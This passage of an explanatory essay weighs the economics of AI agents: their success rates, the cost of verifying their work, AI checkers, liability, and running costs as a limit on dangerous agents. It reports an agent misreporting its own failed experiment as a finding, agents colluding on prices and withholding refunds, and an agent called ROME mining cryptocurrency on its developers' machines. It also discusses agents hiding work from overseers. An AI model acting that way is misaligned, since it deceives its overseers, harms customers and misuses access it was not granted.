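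An agent's criticism was more useful during the work than as a final verdict. The Center for AI Safety had a critic agent review each draft as a demanding client would, and the worker revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center reports that this improved the results but doesn't say by how much. A critic can help even if it misses most faults, because the worker can fix the ones it finds. But a client who uses the same critic to decide what to pay for pays for any faulty work it misses.

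### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give agents work that is needed but has no price. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help doubled from 23% to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run models for users. TechRadar also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

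Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, a possibility that OpenAI itself raised, according to Infobae. Better delegation would still make the agents more useful, but the improvement would then be weaker evidence that the models had become more capable.

Delegation can be worthwhile even when agents fail more than half the time. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, a failed attempt is useless, and the researcher always recognises failure. Ignoring the cost of compute, delegating at a 46% success rate saves time if the review takes less than 46% of the three hours, or about 83 minutes. At March's success rate, the limit was 41 minutes. A researcher can glance at a report on a training run in far less time than that, but may need longer to find a subtle fault in new code.

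OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers come closer to measuring value to the user than a success rate does. But the questions were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells such agents.

### Work that is mostly right

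Epoch AI, a research institute, tested agents on its own staff's work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score of 100% as meeting every requirement Epoch would set for an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task.

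Hong and colleagues count an output that meets 65% of the requirements as a failed task because a person has to find and fix each mistake, so it doesn't provide 65% of the value. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. To catch this, a reviewer would have to check how the experiment worked instead of just reading its conclusions.

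If an agent meets each of a task's ten requirements 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but one benchmark found a similar gap between meeting many requirements and meeting all of them. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 office tasks built from thousands of emails, messages and other files. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements of any model tested, yet met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models made obvious mistakes, such as producing unusable files. Stronger models got the obvious parts right but missed details that appeared only when someone combined several sources, so a reviewer would also take longer to find their mistakes.

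An agent's value can rise suddenly when it stops needing corrections. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate making such charts. A person can check within seconds whether one is good enough.

Finding a fault in an agent's work adds no value if the agent can't fix it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The people who had written those papers rejected both of the agents' versions. Automated reviews had already raised many of the same objections, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The researchers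 who ran the test then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the versions they were judging.

### Agents that run shops

A shop makes it easier to compare revenue with costs. In Vending-Bench, a simulation from the testing company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In results from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with about $840 for a person who tried once. But its worst run ended with less than $500. Some agents misread a delivery date, concluded that their orders had failed and never recovered.

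In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent based on Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money in its first month. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

Anthropic later gave the shopkeeper a newer model and better tools, and added a second agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds and store credits rose. The two agents also spent some nights exchanging messages about eternity. The shop began to make money, though Anthropic doubted that the manager was the reason. A fixed procedure that made the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price appeared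 to help more. Both agents ran on Claude, so they may have shared an eagerness to please.

These models are more than a year old, and a shop's profit is an incomplete measure of value. In the Harvard simulation, agents raised profits partly at customers' expense, by withholding refunds and colluding on prices.

### The argument that checking will become the main limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that economies will soon have more machine-made work than people can verify. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) They classify work by how much it costs to automate and how much it costs people to verify:

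| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A short program with good tests belongs in the safe industrial zone. A ten-year investment plan that an agent writes in minutes, and that nobody can judge for years, belongs in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues expect that zone to grow because producing work gets cheaper while human checking doesn't, because AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check, and because companies that deploy agents don't bear the full loss from mistakes. The worst case is what they call a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it doesn't do what people need.

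### Whether producing keeps getting cheaper

Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of any task with measurable results to fall towards the cost of the compute it uses, even if the task is prestigious or requires years of training. They also expect AI to make more things measurable and so widen the range of tasks it can take over.

One objection is that cheaper tokens don't always make results cheaper. Measured at list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent work in October than in September. The Center for AI Safety gave Fable 5 three times the budget of other models because its tokens cost more. On the office tasks, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Fable 5.

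Higher spending doesn't refute the premise, because people may only be buying more work. The cost of failed attempts is a better reason to doubt it. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every freelance project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average professional's $600. The premise is therefore much stronger for work that agents usually get right than for work they usually get wrong. Their success rate on freelance projects has been rising quickly, which favours Catalini and colleagues' argument.

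### Whether checking by people stays expensive

People have limited time, and they need experience to judge difficult work. RAND, a research organisation, describes expert grading of language models' answers as costly and slow. Catalini and colleagues add two reasons why good checkers may become scarcer. People usually become experts by doing routine work, so if agents take that work, fewer beginners will learn enough to check it. Experts also have an incentive to record what they know as training data, which helps replace them.

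There are early signs of such a change in how people learn. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI's researchers now ask one another for less help with technical problems, and one team stopped holding support sessions staffed by people. Agents seem to be giving that help instead. This doesn't show that the researchers are learning less, since agents can also teach well. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-driven practice to help people master skills faster.

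Formal proof is a strong objection to the idea that the effort of checking limits the value of agents' work. Lean checked all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Hindustan Times described, so people no longer necessarily have to do a lot of checking when a proof is long. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

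Automated tests can do something similar for ordinary software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects in which scientists used agents to update or rebuild research programs. In one, agents rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where fragments of genetic material belong in a genome. The team ran the old and new programs on 10,000 short readings from yeast, and the results agreed on more than 99.8% of them, so nobody had to compare the programs line by line. But this test relied on the old program for the right answers, and a new scientific method has no old program to compare it with. Across the eight projects, much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying it, and the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their results made scientific sense.

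Catalini and colleagues accept that some checking is easy. The first popular AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can verify in seconds. They expect checking to become difficult as agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes. Their argument is good when applied to business plans and open-ended research, but weaker for mathematics, where a proof checker can handle very long work as reliably as short work.

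Sampling weakens the premise further, because checking need not grow as fast as output. If an agent is right about 95% of the time, a random sample of 400 outputs will usually give its accuracy to within about two percentage points, whether it has produced 10,000 outputs or 10 million. In the earlier example, a principal who knew the agent was right more than 95% of the time could stop checking every output. But a sample of 400 provides little information about a rare mistake that could bankrupt the company, and the principal has to take a new sample whenever the model or the work changes.

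### Whether AI checkers can fill the gap

Agents could take over the checking if their compute were the only cost. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* (2026) reports that monitoring at OpenAI can use about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring a task that uses $5 of compute would cost $1.

Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because mistakes that both systems miss get through. Suppose the agent's accuracy falls to 70% on harder tasks and the principal believes that the checker passes 30% of wrong outputs. Under the net value formula, the principal expects to gain $15.50 per task. If the checker really passes 60%, the principal loses $20.50 per task and keeps giving the agents more work. With these pass rates, the principal expects a gain but makes a loss whenever the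 agent's accuracy is between about 63% and 76%.

Shared errors make it important to measure an AI checker's performance, but they don't justify rejecting all AI checkers. Even the checker that passes 60% of wrong outputs reduces the loss on these harder tasks from $55 without a check to $20.50. The danger is in using the check to justify deploying an agent that should not be doing the work at all. A company that trusted the acceptance rates from the judge of freelance work would have made this mistake.

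### Who bears the loss

A company may have good reason to skip a check even when it knows how much the check is worth. Suppose the company that deploys the agent in the original example receives the full $100 for each correct output but bears only $50 of the $400 loss from a wrong one. Its customers, or people with no connection to it, bear the other $350.

| Average per task | No check | Check |
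|---|---|---|
| Gain to the company | $65 | $58 |
| Loss to others | $70 | $21 |
| **Net value to everyone** | **−$5** | **$37** |

The company earns $7 more by skipping the check, but everyone together loses $42. With these figures, the company gains from checking only if it bears more than $100 of the loss. Catalini and colleagues call the harm passed on to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the bad work looks useful when it arrives. Competition makes the problem worse because companies that check their agents' work have higher costs than those that don't.

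If the company were legally liable for the full $400, it would lose $5 per task on unchecked work, and checking would become its best choice. Catalini and colleagues propose liability rules that make companies pay for the risks they create. They also expect companies to sell guaranteed results, with insurance against an agent's mistakes included in the price of its work. An insurer would have to charge at least $80 per task to cover unchecked work and $24 to cover checked work, so it would have a strong reason to insist on a $10 check.

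Liability works less well when victims can't tell who caused their loss, and it can't work if courts or insurers have no way to tell good work from bad. It also depends on someone discovering the error, which is difficult for work in the runaway risk zone.

Catalini and colleagues argue that governments and companies can prevent the growth of unverified work. They recommend public investment in verification, better tools for observing agents and more training for people. Their argument is most convincing for long, open-ended work whose errors harm outsiders. The cost of checking lowers the value of agents but does not cap it when the work is easy to test and the company bears the losses from its own mistakes, as in the translation of the billing program.

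### Whether running costs limit dangerous agents

A dangerous agent also needs compute for as long as it operates, and somebody has to pay for it. If a harmful plan takes weeks and most attempts fail, each success could cost enough to deter whoever is paying.

The argument depends on how quickly agents fail as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents' success rate on software tasks may halve with each fixed increase in task length. An agent that completes half of all 20-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of 40-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 80-hour tasks. Gus Hamilton later found that a different curve fits the same data about as well. On this curve, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour.

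Suppose a plan takes 80 hours of work, each hour costs $20 in compute, and every attempt runs to the end before anyone knows whether it has worked.

| Assumption | Chance of success | Average attempts per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's curve, half of 20-hour tasks completed | 6.25% | 16 | $25,600 |
| The same, with compute at half the price | 6.25% | 16 | $12,800 |
| Ord's curve, half of 40-hour tasks completed | 25% | 4 | $6,400 |
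| Hamilton's curve, half of 20-hour tasks completed | 16% | 6.2 | about $10,000 |

Halving the price of compute halves the cost, but doubling the length of task the agent can handle cuts the cost to a quarter. More reliable models would therefore weaken this limit faster than cheaper compute would. Checking adds to the cost. A company can have an engineer confirm that each stage worked, but an agent hiding from people has to do without that help or pay for it in secret.

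Longer tasks are not always harder for agents. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents can also save their progress between attempts, and an attempt that fails early uses fewer resources than a complete one.

Cost also does little to deter anyone with a large budget. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use agents most each use at least $23,000 worth a day at list prices, nearly enough to pay for one success in the most expensive case above. A criminal group may need only one success and may not care how much its failed attempts harm others. Checking the result may also cost the group little, because it needs no expert to confirm that money has arrived in an account.

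Running costs therefore mainly restrain an agent that has to meet the self-funding condition, because it pays for every failed attempt out of its earnings. They don't restrain an agent that takes compute from someone else, as ROME did when it mined cryptocurrency on its developers' processors, or one whose sponsor is already paying for it and hasn't noticed what it is doing. Whoever controls the machines has to limit such agents.
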